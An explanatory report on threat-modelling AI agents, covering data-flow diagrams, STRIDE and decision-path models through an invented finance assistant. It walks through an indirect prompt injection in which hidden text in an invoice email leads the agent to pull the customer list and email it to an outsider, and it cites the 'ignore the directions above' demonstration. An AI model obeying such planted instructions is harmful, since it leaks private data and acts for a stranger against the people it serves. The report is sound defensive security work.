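# Threat modelling for AI agents that choose their own steps: data-flow diagrams and decision-path models

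## Threat models, data-flow diagrams and agents

Threat modelling means working out, from a description of a system, what an attacker could do to it and how its builders should respond. The result, a threat model, is a structured account of the system, the possible attacks and the planned defences. Teams often start from a data-flow diagram (DFD), which shows where information enters a system, what handles it and where it goes.

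Threat modelling grew up around programs whose steps a programmer fixes in advance. It assumed known code paths and predictable inputs and outputs, according to Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*. An AI agent is a program in which a language model (software that continues a text, one small piece at a time) repeatedly chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again, so the order of its steps does not exist until it runs. One diagram of an agent's data flows covers thousands of possible sequences, most of them harmless. Identifying the harmful ones requires a second kind of model, whose parts are the agent's choices. This report uses "decision-path modelling" for any method whose unit of analysis is a choice or a sequence of choices, though no established method has that name.

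### The four questions

Adam Shostack, who ran threat modelling for Microsoft's secure-development process in the 2000s, reduced the work to four questions. A team asks "What are we working on?", "What can go wrong?" and "What are we going to do about it?", then, once the work is finished, "Did we do a good job?" In *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, Shostack (2024) dates the wording to between 2006 and 2014 and defends it almost word by word.

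The first question is "What are we working on?" rather than "What are we building?" because a team asked what it is building may analyse the whole system, including parts it finished long ago and cannot easily change. The answer is usually a drawing. Asking "What can go wrong?" helps people avoid arguments over what counts as a threat. "What are we going to do about it?" allows for more than a fix. A team can mitigate a risk with a control, eliminate it by redesign, accept it, or transfer it to someone else. The question about whether the team did a good job began as a mechanical check of whether there was a diagram and whether anyone had filed the bugs. It later became a question about whether the exercise was effective and worth the time.

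The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, which Shostack wrote with fourteen other practitioners, sets "a good enough job" as the goal instead. Shostack sees the appeal for beginners but thinks the phrase draws attention away from long-term quality, since it is hard to say what good enough would be. The Manifesto also warns against looking for one perfect representation of a system, because different drawings reveal different problems, and this advice matters a good deal for agents.

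People still learn threat modelling through these questions. *Threat Modeling Intensive with Complete AI* (Yun, 2026) describes a course at the 2026 Black Hat security conference. Students drew data-flow diagrams to establish what they were working on, then used STRIDE, a checklist of six threat types, to look for what could go wrong.

### Data-flow diagrams

Data-flow diagrams are older than threat modelling. Tom DeMarco, who helped popularise them, came across the idea at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the mid-1960s. *Structured Analysis* (DeMarco 2002) recounts how a simulation team under Erna Hoover had drawn a new telephone switch as a network of parts with information flowing between them. The programmers found the official written specifications nearly impossible to work from and used Hoover's drawing, which one of them called "a better spec than the spec". DeMarco began teaching a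 version of the method in 1975, and it spread much further than he expected, into business systems that he later thought it suited badly. By 2001 he regarded data flow as one essential view of a system among several.

Shostack writes in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* that Microsoft chose data-flow diagrams for security work because they are easy to understand and because many attacks travel with the data. The standard notation has four elements. An external entity, drawn as a rectangle, is anything outside the team's control, such as a person or someone else's website. A process, drawn as a circle, is running code. A data store, drawn as two parallel lines, is data at rest, such as a file or a database. A data flow, drawn as an arrow, is information moving between these elements. Microsoft added a fifth element, the trust boundary, which is a dotted line or box separating parts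 of the system that operate at different levels of privilege.

A typical data-flow diagram at Microsoft had between 10 and 150 elements, not counting boundaries. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) includes a diagram of the software that a small company uses to read customers' emails and write market reports for them. Its 46 elements are 10 processes (three of which use a language model), 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 external entities.

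None of the elements in a data-flow diagram represents a decision. The teaching page *Representing Systems With Data Flow Diagrams* explains that the diagram shows all the possible paths, while the rule for choosing among them belongs in a separate procedure specification. This separation works for ordinary software because somebody wrote the procedure, but nobody wrote one for an agent that chooses its own steps.

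### STRIDE

STRIDE comes from a short article that two Microsoft employees wrote for their colleagues in April 1999. It ran in an internal journal and stayed out of public view for more than a decade, according to Shostack + Associates' *20 Years of STRIDE*. Kohnfelder and Garg (1999), in *The threats to our products*, separate three words that everyday speech runs together. A threat is anything that could happen to a system with an undesirable effect, whether or not anyone intends it. A vulnerability is the flaw that makes the threat possible, and an attack is what someone does to exploit the flaw. The six letters stand for types of threat:

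| Threat | What happens | An example from 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | An attacker passes for a legitimate user or resource | A web page imitates the log-on screen and collects passwords |
| Tampering | Someone changes data without authority | An intruder alters data on its way across a network |
| Repudiation | A user can deny an action because nobody can trace it | A sender disowns a message that carried no signature |
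| Information disclosure | People see information they have no right to see | An eavesdropper reads unencrypted traffic |
| Denial of service | The system becomes unavailable or unusable for a time | A flood of malformed packets crashes a server |
| Elevation of privilege | An unprivileged user gains privileged access | An oversized input overruns its space in memory and runs as code with the system's own rights |

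Analysts ask which of the six STRIDE threat types could occur at each element of the diagram. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues call STRIDE the de facto baseline of security threat modelling and attribute this to its ease of use and adaptability.

### The agent loop

The rest of this report uses an invented example, a finance assistant that works for an employee in a company's accounts department. The assistant has five tools, which are outside functions that the model can ask the program to run.

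- `read_inbox` returns the new emails.
- `open_page` fetches a web page.
- `query_customers` searches the customer database.
- `save_note` stores a piece of text, which the program puts back in front of the model in later tasks.
- `send_email` sends a message to any address.

The program around the model works much like the one in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how Codex works internally. Suppose the employee types "answer today's billing questions".

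1. The program assembles a prompt. It contains standing instructions from the developer, a definition of each tool (its name, a description in plain language and the arguments it takes) and the employee's request.
2. The program sends the prompt to the model, which produces either a final message or a request for a tool. Here it requests `read_inbox`.
3. The program runs the tool and appends the result, a batch of emails, to the prompt.
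4. The program sends the longer prompt back. The model might now request `query_customers` with the name of a customer who has asked about an invoice, and after that `send_email` with a reply.
5. The loop ends when the model produces a message for the employee and no further tool request.

A tool call is one use of a tool, with the arguments the model chose for it. A decision point is the moment when the model chooses what happens next. A decision path is the full sequence of choices and calls from the start of a task to its end. In this case the path is short: read the inbox, look up one customer, send one email.

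A model's context is all the text it is given when it makes a choice. In Codex, each new prompt normally begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so an email that the model read at its second choice is still there at its twentieth. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. When the text nears the model's limit, Codex replaces it with a shorter version that preserves the gist. In either case, what the model read early can affect any later choice.

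### Prompt injection

Now one of the emails is hostile. It comes from a customer's address and asks about an invoice. It also contains an instruction, in white type on a white background, for any AI assistant to retrieve the full customer list and send it to an outside address. The employee would see only the question, but the model receives both as text. If the model follows the hidden instruction, the assistant calls `read_inbox`, then `query_customers`, then `send_email`. It would call the same tools in the same order for a legitimate reply, but with different arguments. This is an attack path, a decision path that an attacker can cause and that ends in harm.

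Prompt injection is a technique in which an attacker places text in an agent's input so that the model follows it as an instruction. The name dates from September 2022, when *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) reported a demonstration by Riley Goodside. Goodside had asked OpenAI's GPT-3 model to translate a sentence into French. The sentence was an instruction to ignore the directions above and answer "Haha pwned!!", and the model followed it.

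Goodside's was a direct injection, because he was both user and attacker. In an indirect injection, the attacker puts the text where someone else's session will read it, as with the customer's email. NVIDIA's *Agentic Autonomy Levels and Security* considers the indirect form more serious, since a direct injection typically affects only the attacker's own session. It also says that any such attack requires a way for the attacker to get text into the system and an effect for that text to trigger. In the finance assistant, `read_inbox` is the way in, and the effect is a database query followed by an outgoing email.

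Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into, say, a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can stop SQL injection completely with parameterised queries, which make the database treat the input as data whatever it contains. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that the comparison misleads people into expecting an equally complete fix for prompt injection. It points out that a language model has no separate channels for instructions and data, and predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. Developers can label some of that text as more authoritative, as Codex does by ranking system messages above user messages, and can train models to respect the ranking. These measures probably make an attack harder, but they don't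 make the model process instructions separately from data.

David C thinks a better comparison is the confused deputy, a program with privileges that someone without them steers into acting for them. Ordinary confused deputies can be fixed, but a language model is "inherently confusable", so the designer has to plan for it to go wrong and limit what it can do when that happens.

Attackers have already tried this on real inboxes. In October, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Barracuda had found phishing messages designed to manipulate both the human reader and an AI assistant. Another security company, Sublime Security, observed a campaign on 22 October that is even closer to the invented case. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes its fake invoices for about $88,000, mostly addressed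 to financial controllers. The invoices carried instructions for email agents, written in invisible Unicode characters and set in white one-pixel type.

### Who fixes the path

How far an analyst can foresee an attack path depends on who settles the order of the steps. NVIDIA sorts systems into four levels of autonomy on roughly this basis. The company could have built its finance assistant at any of them:

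| Level | Who settles the order | The finance assistant at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0: inference API | No order to settle: one request, one call to one model | The employee pastes in an email and gets a summary |
| 1: deterministic system | The programmer, in advance | Code reads an email, looks up the sender and has the model draft a reply, in that order every time |
| 2: weakly autonomous system | The programmer draws the branches, and the model picks among them at fixed points | The model sorts each email as an invoice question, a change of address or a complaint, and code runs the matching routine |
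| 3: fully autonomous system | The model, as it goes | The open loop with five tools |

A level 1 system has a single path, which an analyst can easily trace. A level 2 system has more than one, but no branch leads back to an earlier point, so every path ends and the number of paths is finite. An analyst can list them all and mark each one on which untrusted text reaches a risky tool. A hostile email might still make the assistant take the wrong branch, but only one that the programmer defined.

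At level 3 the graph contains a loop. After any tool call the model may choose any tool, including the one it just used, so the number of possible paths multiplies with every step and is unlimited unless someone caps the number of steps. It is impractical to list the paths in advance or predict which one a particular email will trigger.

The levels measure how hard a system's behaviour is to predict, not how dangerous it is. In NVIDIA's experience, most of the risk comes from the tools. A level 3 agent without any sensitive tool can do little worse than misinform people, while a level 1 system can hold a sensitive tool quite safely if no untrusted text reaches it. The finance assistant is hard to predict because it runs an open loop, and its tools are risky because it reads whatever strangers send and can query private records and email anyone.

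For an agent that chooses its own steps, the question "what are we working on?" needs a fuller answer than usual. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* asks teams to map how the system builds its prompts, what memory it reads, which tools it can invoke, what outside data it receives and where a person must give approval. Most of this can be shown on a data-flow diagram.

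## Drawing the data-flow diagram and finding its limits

A data-flow diagram of the finance assistant fits on one page. Its external entities are the employee, outside correspondents (customers and anyone else who can email the department) and websites. It has two processes, the agent program and the language model, and three data stores: the mailbox, the customer database and the saved notes. Thirteen data flows connect them.

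- The employee sends the program a request, and the program returns a final message.
- The program sends the model a prompt, and the model returns a message or a tool request.
- Correspondents' emails arrive in the mailbox, and the program reads them from there.
- The program sends emails to correspondents.
- The program requests web pages, and websites return them.
- The program queries the customer database, and the database returns records.
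- The program writes notes to the store and reads them back in later tasks.

One trust boundary separates the company, including the employee, from correspondents and websites. Another surrounds the customer database, because most staff have no right to read all of it.

### STRIDE, element by element

*A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2015) describes the STRIDE procedure in four steps. A team first draws the diagram and lists its security assumptions. It then matches each element to the threat types that apply to that kind of element, works through a checklist of concrete threats for each match, and writes up the real ones.

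The matching follows a fixed table. External entities are open to spoofing and repudiation. Data flows and data stores are open to tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, and processes are open to all six types. For the finance assistant this gives 66 pairs of element and threat type, of which 39 come from the data flows. Teams usually shorten the work by analysing similar elements once, which Microsoft calls reduction. Here are some of the threats that the exercise finds:

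| Element | Threat type | Threat to the finance assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Outside correspondents | Spoofing | Someone forges a customer's address, and the assistant replies with that customer's account details |
| Outside correspondents | Repudiation | A customer asks for a change of bank details and later denies it |
| Language model | Tampering | Instructions hidden in an email enter the prompt and change what the model does next |
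| Saved notes | Tampering | A hostile email leads the assistant to save a false note, which the model reads in later tasks |
| Customer database | Information disclosure | The program's account can read every customer's record, although a billing reply needs only one |
| Page requests | Information disclosure | The program requests a web address with customer data written into it, and the site's owner reads the data |
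| Agent program | Repudiation | The log records each email under the employee's name, so nobody can tell whether the employee or the assistant chose to send it |
| Agent program | Denial of service | A flood of very long emails uses up the department's budget for the model |
| Agent program | Elevation of privilege | A stranger who is only allowed to send email gets the assistant to query the customer database |

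The team gets this useful list without running the agent. Several of the threats have ordinary fixes. For example, the company can give the program a database account with fewer permissions, or log the assistant's actions separately from the employee's.

The attack in the hostile invoice email from the previous section is split across separate entries here. The email's hidden text is tampering with the model, its use of the assistant's rights is elevation of privilege, and the over-broad database account makes the full customer list available. STRIDE has no step for joining these entries into one attack. An experienced analyst would probably see the connection, but a beginner could fill in every row and miss it.

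### An audit that began with a diagram

The best recent case for data-flow diagrams comes from an audit of OpenClaw, an agent that people install on their own computers, where it can use their files, browser, stored passwords and messaging apps. In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the code outside the model that builds prompts, runs tools, writes to memory and checks permissions. They knew of no earlier systematic audit of such code, so they began by drawing OpenClaw's data flows to decide which flaws to look for.

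Their diagram has three main trust boundaries. The first is where user input enters the agent's core, the second is where the core hands work to a tool or an add-on skill, and the third is between the agent and the network. At each boundary they asked what attacker-controlled data crosses it, what privileged operation follows, and which component handles the transition. They used the component to identify which code to inspect.

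They then applied STRIDE, with some changes. They left out denial of service, because it mostly shows up only in a running system, and repudiation, because it concerns logs. They split tampering in two, since untrusted text can corrupt a prompt and can also corrupt what the agent passes to a tool, and different code is responsible for each. This gave them five classes of flaw:

- prompt handling
- tool and skill execution
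- permission and isolation
- network and communication
- authentication and authorisation

For these classes they wrote search rules for two standard code-scanning tools, 47 for Semgrep and 30 for CodeQL. (Three of the Semgrep rules cover web-page flaws outside the five classes.)

To test the rules, Zhang and colleagues gathered all 602 security advisories, or public notices of a flaw, that OpenClaw published between 31 January and 15 May 2026, and recovered suitable vulnerable code for 446 of them. They wrote the rules from the 229 of these published before 1 April and tested them once on the 217 published later. Adding the new rules to the general-purpose ones raised the share of later flaws detected from 21.7% to 66.8% for Semgrep and from 13.8% to 75.1% for CodeQL. Both tools did about as well on the later flaws as on the earlier ones, so the rules were not simply fitted to old bugs.

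Those figures are generous, though, because a flaw counted as detected if a tool flagged anything in a file that the eventual fix changed, even if the warning was about something else. When Zhang and colleagues ran the rules on all of OpenClaw's current code, each tool produced more than 3,400 warnings. They checked 50 of these by hand and judged 6 correct, a precision of 12%. They also had no comparison group that listed flaws without a diagram, so the detection rates are direct evidence for the rules but only indirect evidence for the diagram that suggested them.

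The largest group of advisories, 77 in all, described ways around an authorisation check. The next largest were path traversal, where an attacker reaches files outside the permitted folder (31), and command injection (30). These are familiar coding faults, and they are serious because an agent has so much authority. Zhang and colleagues excluded failures that depend on the model's own judgement from the audit. A company could fix every flaw of the kinds they looked for and still have an assistant that emails its customer list to a stranger after reading an instruction to do so in an invoice.

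### What the arrows leave out

A data-flow diagram does not show the order of steps. Suppose the assistant opens a supplier's web page and then looks up a customer. The request for the page cannot contain the customer's details, because the assistant does not have them yet. If it looks up the customer first, the request can leak those details in the web address. Both runs use the same four arrows, so an analyst who wants to forbid only the risky order cannot identify it on the diagram.

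The diagram also doesn't show conditions. The company might allow an outgoing email only to an address already in the customer's record, or only after the employee approves it. Someone can write the rule next to the arrow for outgoing email, but the notation can't be used to check whether the rule is applied on every route to that arrow.

The diagram also doesn't show what the agent has read. The prompt grows with every step, but a single arrow from the program to the model represents every version of it, whether or not it contains a stranger's email. Tracking that history through a system requires separate techniques.

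Other diagrams can show some of this. Johnstone, a researcher at Edith Cowan University, applied STRIDE to UML activity diagrams, which resemble flowcharts and show the order of actions and where they branch. He concluded from a standard case study that such a diagram can produce a more effective threat model. One case study is weak evidence, and whoever draws an activity diagram must still know the order of actions in advance.

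### Data, code and trust boundaries

Critics had described deeper problems with the notation before agents became common. In *Security Threat Modeling*, Sion, Yskout and colleagues (2020) argued that data-flow diagrams lack four kinds of information that a security analysis needs: security concepts, a model of the data, links between layers of the system, and deployment. Theirs is a position paper with no experiment, and it supports the argument with reasons and the example of a hospital system that copies patient records to a cloud service.

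For agents, the most important shortcoming of a data-flow diagram is that it describes data only through the labels on its arrows. A reader of the hospital diagram cannot tell whether the "health data" on one arrow is the same as the "health data" on another, or which data is sensitive. The diagram also doesn't show whether the recipient will treat what it receives as data or as code. The arrow carrying a database query looks the same as the arrow carrying a patient's record, although the database will execute the query. Sion and colleagues trace SQL injection and EFAIL, a 2018 attack on encrypted email, to this confusion between data and code.

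Marking the arrows whose contents the recipient executes is the obvious fix in ordinary software, but it works poorly for the finance assistant. A customer's email is data when the model summarises it and acts as code when the model follows instructions in it, yet the arrow is the same in both cases. A cautious analyst would have to mark every flow whose contents end up in the prompt: the employee's request, the emails, the web pages, the saved notes and even the customer records, since customers supply some of the text in them. That many marks would give a correct warning but little help in deciding where to act.

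The other shortcomings apply to agents in more familiar ways:

- **Security concepts.** The notation has no precise way to show existing defences or what an attacker is supposed to be capable of. If the company's mail server already rejects forged senders, the spoofing threat in the table above shrinks, but the drawing stays the same.
- **Links between layers.** One part of a system often relies on a guarantee from a layer below it. The hospital's link to the cloud is private because a standard protocol encrypts it, and the word "encrypted" on the arrow does not explain this. The finance assistant relies on its mail provider in a similar way.
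- **Deployment.** The diagram does not show where things run. If the assistant's notes are on one employee's laptop, a false note harms that employee's tasks. If the whole department shares the store, the note reaches everyone.

Trust boundaries don't reliably fill these gaps, because Sion and colleagues found that people use the same line to mean different things. It can separate levels of trust or privilege, record an assumption about where the attacker is, or show which parts run in the same place. The hospital diagram mixes all three. The boxes around the hospital and the cloud service show location, while a smaller box inside the cloud marks a difference in privilege. The box around the cloud might also mean that attackers are outside it, even if the box around the hospital doesn't mean that.

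The finance assistant's outer boundary has the same ambiguity. It accurately shows what is located inside the company, but it stops being useful for marking attackers as outside once an attacker's email arrives in the mailbox. The attacker's text is then inside the company, and the next flow takes it to the program without crossing the boundary again.

Shostack, who discussed the paper in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Threat Model Thursday*, suggested another meaning of "boundary": a place where some control separates principals, meaning parties with their own rights and interests. The control is what makes the boundary exist. An analyst who accepts this can check what enforces each line in the diagram. A login with limited rights enforces the line around the customer database. The finance assistant has no control between an email and the model's instructions, so a line drawn there would mark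 a separation that nothing enforces.

### A sketch or a specification

Defenders of data-flow diagrams can accept most of these criticisms and still keep the diagram. They see it as a shared sketch that gets people talking about the same system, and they think people use it because it is simple. Sion and colleagues concede that the notation is simple, that a team can start with a coarse diagram and add detail later, and that people without a software background can take part because the diagrams don't require knowledge of a particular technology.

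They argue that information missing from the diagram is at best written beside it as assumptions, and at worst known only to the people who were in the room, who may forget it or remember it differently. In the worst case, the threat model is hard for anyone else to repeat or update. Sion and colleagues would prefer a dedicated modelling language, but accept that a richer language is harder to adopt and that no single one is likely to suit every system.

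Shostack objected to their asking whether the diagrams are "enough", as if one standard applied to everybody, and he encouraged readers to weigh the trade-offs for their own organisation. In *Contextualisation of Data Flow Diagrams for Security Analysis*, Faily and Scandariato (2020) agreed both that the diagrams' limited meaning makes them hard to reason about and that adding to them endangers their simplicity. In a pilot study, they left the diagram unchanged and read it alongside separate models of the system's requirements and users, which was enough to find flows of untrusted data. This seems the better approach for an agent, because the facts missing from the finance assistant's diagram are mostly about sequences, and adding symbols to a diagram of places will not express them well.

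Schneider, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues (2024) also tested whether the diagram helps, in *How Dataflow Diagrams Impact Software Security Analysis*. They gave 24 master's students six questions about the security of web applications made of many small services. Each student worked on one application with only its source code and a short description, and on a similar one with a detailed data-flow diagram as well. The students averaged 6.75 out of 9 with the diagram and 4.79 without it, a 41% improvement, and took about the same time. Scores improved most on a question about which other services a given service connects to, where the average doubled.

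This is good evidence that a diagram helps people find their way around a system. But the questions asked for facts, such as a port number or whether a connection was encrypted, and many of the answers were in the diagram's annotations. Schneider and colleagues also noticed that the diagrams have no explicit way to show that something is absent, which they considered the hardest problem to solve. For example, such a diagram could not explicitly show that an approval step is missing before `send_email`.

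Diagrams have helped less when people had to judge whether threats were real. Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats*, asked 98 students in two countries to tell real threats from fabricated ones. The students found data-flow diagrams more useful when they also had a sequence diagram, which shows messages between parts of a system in the order they occur. But having both diagrams did not make them significantly better at the task. Mbaka (2025), in *Security Threat Analysis and Risk Assessment*, describes performance with and without the data-flow diagram as statistically equivalent, which is a stronger result than failing to detect a difference.

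*Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2024) set out in advance the plan for a follow-up experiment comparing diagrams with advice from a language model. According to Mbaka's summary, students given a diagram, the advice or both did no better than students given neither. Most participants in this research were students, as Mbaka acknowledges, so practitioners who know their own system might get more from a diagram.

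Over three years, Scandariato and colleagues measured how well 57 master's students found threats. Their main results come from the first two years, when ten teams applied STRIDE to a design for an online newspaper system that had no security controls yet. An average team found 21 real threats, reported 5 that were wrong and overlooked 39. About four-fifths of what the teams reported was correct (a precision of 0.81), but they found only about a third of the threats present (a recall of 0.36). The researchers counted overlooked threats against STRIDE's own catalogue, so the students missed threats that their reference material described.

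The teams spent about half an hour per correct threat, and those that spent longer did not find more. The students thought the method fairly easy and did not seem aware of how much they had missed. One team found 53 threats and overlooked only 2, so thorough work is possible with this procedure, but the low average suggests that a completed STRIDE table is weak evidence that a team has found everything. An agent adds threats that depend on combinations of steps, which a per-element checklist does not cover.

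### Adding AI to the diagram

Several groups have tried to adapt the method to AI by expanding the range of threats it covers. *ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) adds a seventh type of threat to STRIDE, "A" for attacks specific to AI agents, which includes prompt injection, context poisoning, subverted reasoning and unsafe tool use. It also automates the analysis by having three models that can read images identify threats from a picture of the system's diagram, then using OpenAI's gpt-oss model to combine their lists into one.

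Bandara and colleagues trained the image-reading models on about 1,200 synthetic records with labelled threats. They call the results accurate, but their evidence is mainly training curves and examples. In the examples, a model that had detected only prompt injection before training also detected context poisoning and unsafe tool use afterwards, and suggested defences for each. The curves show signs of overfitting, where a model learns details of its training examples that don't apply to new ones. The team set aside a sixth of the data for testing, but the paper doesn't report precision or recall, so readers can't tell how many threats ASTRIDE misses or how many it reports wrongly.

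The new category is still a sensible reminder, because an analyst who checks the finance assistant against seven categories is less likely to forget prompt injection than one who uses six. But "unsafe tool use" would appear on the diagram only once, attached to the agent program, and the diagram would not distinguish a harmless sequence of tool calls from a damaging one.

Another approach adds AI assets to the diagram. These are the parts of an AI system that an attacker might want to steal or corrupt. In *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems*, Von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues (2024) present ThreatFinderAI, a tool that explicitly represents assets such as prompts and pre-trained models and uses public catalogues of AI attacks to suggest threats to them. To evaluate it, they asked participants to recreate a threat model that security experts had made for a healthcare platform,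 and also tried the tool on an application built around a language model. They report that participants found the tool usable and that it helped identify threats.

*Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) goes further in the same direction. Analysts first list what an attacker could gain control of, through the product itself or through its third-party components. Software then compares this list with a knowledge base that lists the capabilities each known attack requires. This adds conditions that an ordinary data-flow diagram lacks, but they concern what an attacker controls, not what the agent has already read or done.

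Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues tested three of these AI-aware methods on the language-model parts of the email and market-report system from the previous section. They searched the literature, narrowed 337 papers to 8, and chose ThreatFinderAI; the AI-as-a-Service framework, which applies STRIDE to groups of AI assets; and ADMIn, which focuses on attacks against datasets, models and inputs. They then compared the results with a list of ten security risks for language-model applications from OWASP, a non-profit software-security organisation.

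| Risk on the OWASP list | AI-as-a-Service framework | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data and model poisoning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unbounded consumption of resources | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supply-chain vulnerabilities | No | No | No |
| Improper handling of the model's output | No | No | No |
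| Excessive agency | No | No | No |
| Leakage of the system prompt | No | No | No |
| Misinformation | No | No | No |

The tenth risk did not apply to this system. Excessive agency means giving a model more power to act than is safe, especially when nobody checks its output before it takes effect. The finance assistant fits this description.

Seven members of the company's development team then rated the methods. ThreatFinderAI scored highest on every question, and one developer called prompt injection "a real eye-opener". The ratings are first impressions, because the developers had read a report on the methods but had not applied any of them. The coverage results are also limited, because they come from one system and the researchers themselves decided which threats matched which OWASP risks, leaving out unclear matches.

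The choice of system may also have affected the result for excessive agency. Microsoft's workflow software coordinated the steps in which language models processed emails and wrote reports, so the models probably had less freedom than a model in an open loop. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues offer a different explanation. They regard excessive agency mainly as a problem of people relying too much on a model's output, and they want threat models to show who is responsible for checking that output. A simpler explanation, which would also apply to the finance assistant, is that all three methods attach threats to processes, data flows or assets, and a model's freedom to choose and combine its tools doesn't fit any of these categories.

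## Drawing the agent's decisions

A decision-path model shows the choices open to an agent and where each choice leads. An analyst draws it alongside the data-flow diagram, which shows where information goes but not the agent's choices.

### A choice and its history

He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, set out the agent loop formally as groundwork for a defence against prompt injection. Let $T$ be the user's task, $A_t$ the action that the language model takes at step $t$, and $O_t$ the results of that action. The history at step $t$ contains the task and everything that has happened since:

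$$H_t = (T, A_1, O_1, \dots, A_{t-1}, O_{t-1})$$

The language model, written $\pi$, chooses its next action from that history:

$$A_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid H_t)$$

The symbol $\sim$ means the choice is random, with probabilities that depend on the history. An action can include text and one or more tool calls, each with its own arguments. The program runs the calls and adds their results to the history, which becomes $H_{t+1}$. The loop ends with the first action that contains no tool call. A decision path is the sequence $A_1, O_1, A_2, O_2, \dots, A_n$, where $A_n$ is that final action.

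Since the choice is random, the same inbox can produce a different path on each run, so one harmless test run is weak evidence that other runs will be harmless.

In an indirect injection, the attacker controls part of the results. When the finance assistant reads the hostile invoice email, $O_1$ contains the attacker's text, and so do $H_2$ and every later history.

Some attacks need a tool that the user's task would never use, such as a payment during a request for a summary. Others need only different arguments for tools that the task already uses. He et al. consider attacks on arguments harder to stop, since removing tools doesn't help. The hostile invoice is an attack on arguments, so a model that recorded only tool names would show the same path for the theft and an honest reply.

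### What to record at each decision point

For each decision point, an analyst should record:

- the options, including the option to stop
- the text that can influence the choice
- whose authority each call uses
- any check between the choice and its effect
- whether anyone can undo the effect

The finance assistant returns to the same decision point after every call, so one table is enough. The same text can influence the choice of any option: the employee's request, the developer's instructions, the saved notes, and any emails, pages and customer records the assistant has read so far.

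| Option | Authority | Check | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_inbox` | The program's access to the mailbox | None | It changes nothing outside, but the emails stay in the context |
| `open_page` | The company's internet connection | None | No, the site's owner already has the request |
| `query_customers` | A database account that can read every customer's record | None | It changes nothing outside, but the records stay in the context |
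| `save_note` | The program's access to the note store | None | Yes, but later tasks may already have used the note |
| `send_email` | The employee's name and mail account | None | No |
| Stop and answer | None needed | The employee reads the answer | The employee can ignore it |

The authority column reveals confused deputy problems, in which a program uses its own permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. For example, a stranger's email may cause a database query, but the database checks only the program's account.

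The check column is worth filling in even when every entry is "None". Schneider and colleagues found that data-flow diagrams had no explicit way to show that something is absent. *AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) solves this for checks by representing each move as a triple of the agent, the check and the target, with $\bot$ marking a missing check. An analyst can then search for every unchecked move to a sensitive tool.

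The more agents act rather than just read, the more it matters whether their effects can be undone. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to outside services. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) describes Stein's analysis of 177,436 tools from public MCP repositories, in which tools that directly change something outside the agent grew from 27% to 65% of tool use between November 2024 and February 2026.

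### Counting the paths

Suppose the company caps the assistant at six tool calls per task, one at a time. Ignoring the arguments, there are 5 possible sequences of one call, 25 of two calls, and so on:

$$5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3{,}125 + 15{,}625 = 19{,}530$$

A seventh call would add another 78,125. The data-flow diagram has the same thirteen flows whatever the cap.

Five tools is also a small number. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) counts 1,856 tools on 100 MCP servers, or about 19 per server. An agent connected to one average server could make almost 50 million sequences of up to six calls. Nobody can review that many paths, and most differ only in ways that don't matter for security, such as whether the assistant opened two web pages or three.

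### Grouping paths by a few facts

The remedy is to replace the full history with the answers to a few yes/no questions about it. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) does this for household robots and self-driving cars. It reduces each detailed situation to a list of true-or-false facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. With $n$ facts there are at most $2^n$ states, and fewer once an expert rules out impossible combinations.

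Two facts are enough for the finance assistant's main risk: whether it has read untrusted text, and whether it has read private data. For simplicity, count emails and web pages as untrusted and customer records as private. The 19,530 sequences then fall into four states:

| State | Untrusted text read | Private data read | Next state after `read_inbox` or `open_page` | Next state after `query_customers` | Sequences that end here |
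|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | No | No | Untrusted | Private | 126 |
| Untrusted | Yes | No | Untrusted | Both | 5,334 |
| Private | No | Yes | Both | Private | 966 |
| Both | Yes | Yes | Both | Both | 13,104 |

The other two tools, `save_note` and `send_email`, don't change the state. Four states and five tools make 20 possible moves, which an analyst can check by hand. The dangerous moves are `send_email` and `open_page` in the state "Both", where a stranger's text can influence the call and there is private data to leak. The assistant can reach "Both" in two calls, in either order, and nothing prevents it from making one of the dangerous calls next.

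This answer also holds without the cap of six calls. Once a fact becomes true, it stays true for the rest of the task, so a path of any length changes state at most twice.

The four states show where an attack is possible, but grouping removes the details that would distinguish an attack from ordinary work. When the agent answers a genuine billing question, it also reads an email, looks up a customer and sends a message, so it passes through the same states as in the theft. An analyst could add a fact, such as whether the recipient is the customer who wrote in, but each new yes-or-no fact can double the number of states, and a model with ten facts can have 1,024. It makes sense to start from one specific harm and add only the facts relevant to it.

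The drawing also simplifies some cases that matter. Customers write some of the text in their own records, and emails can contain private data, so a cautious company might label each as both private and untrusted. A task that begins with a note saved from a hostile email should start in "Untrusted", not "Clean". Handling these cases correctly requires exact rules for how labels pass from one piece of data to another.

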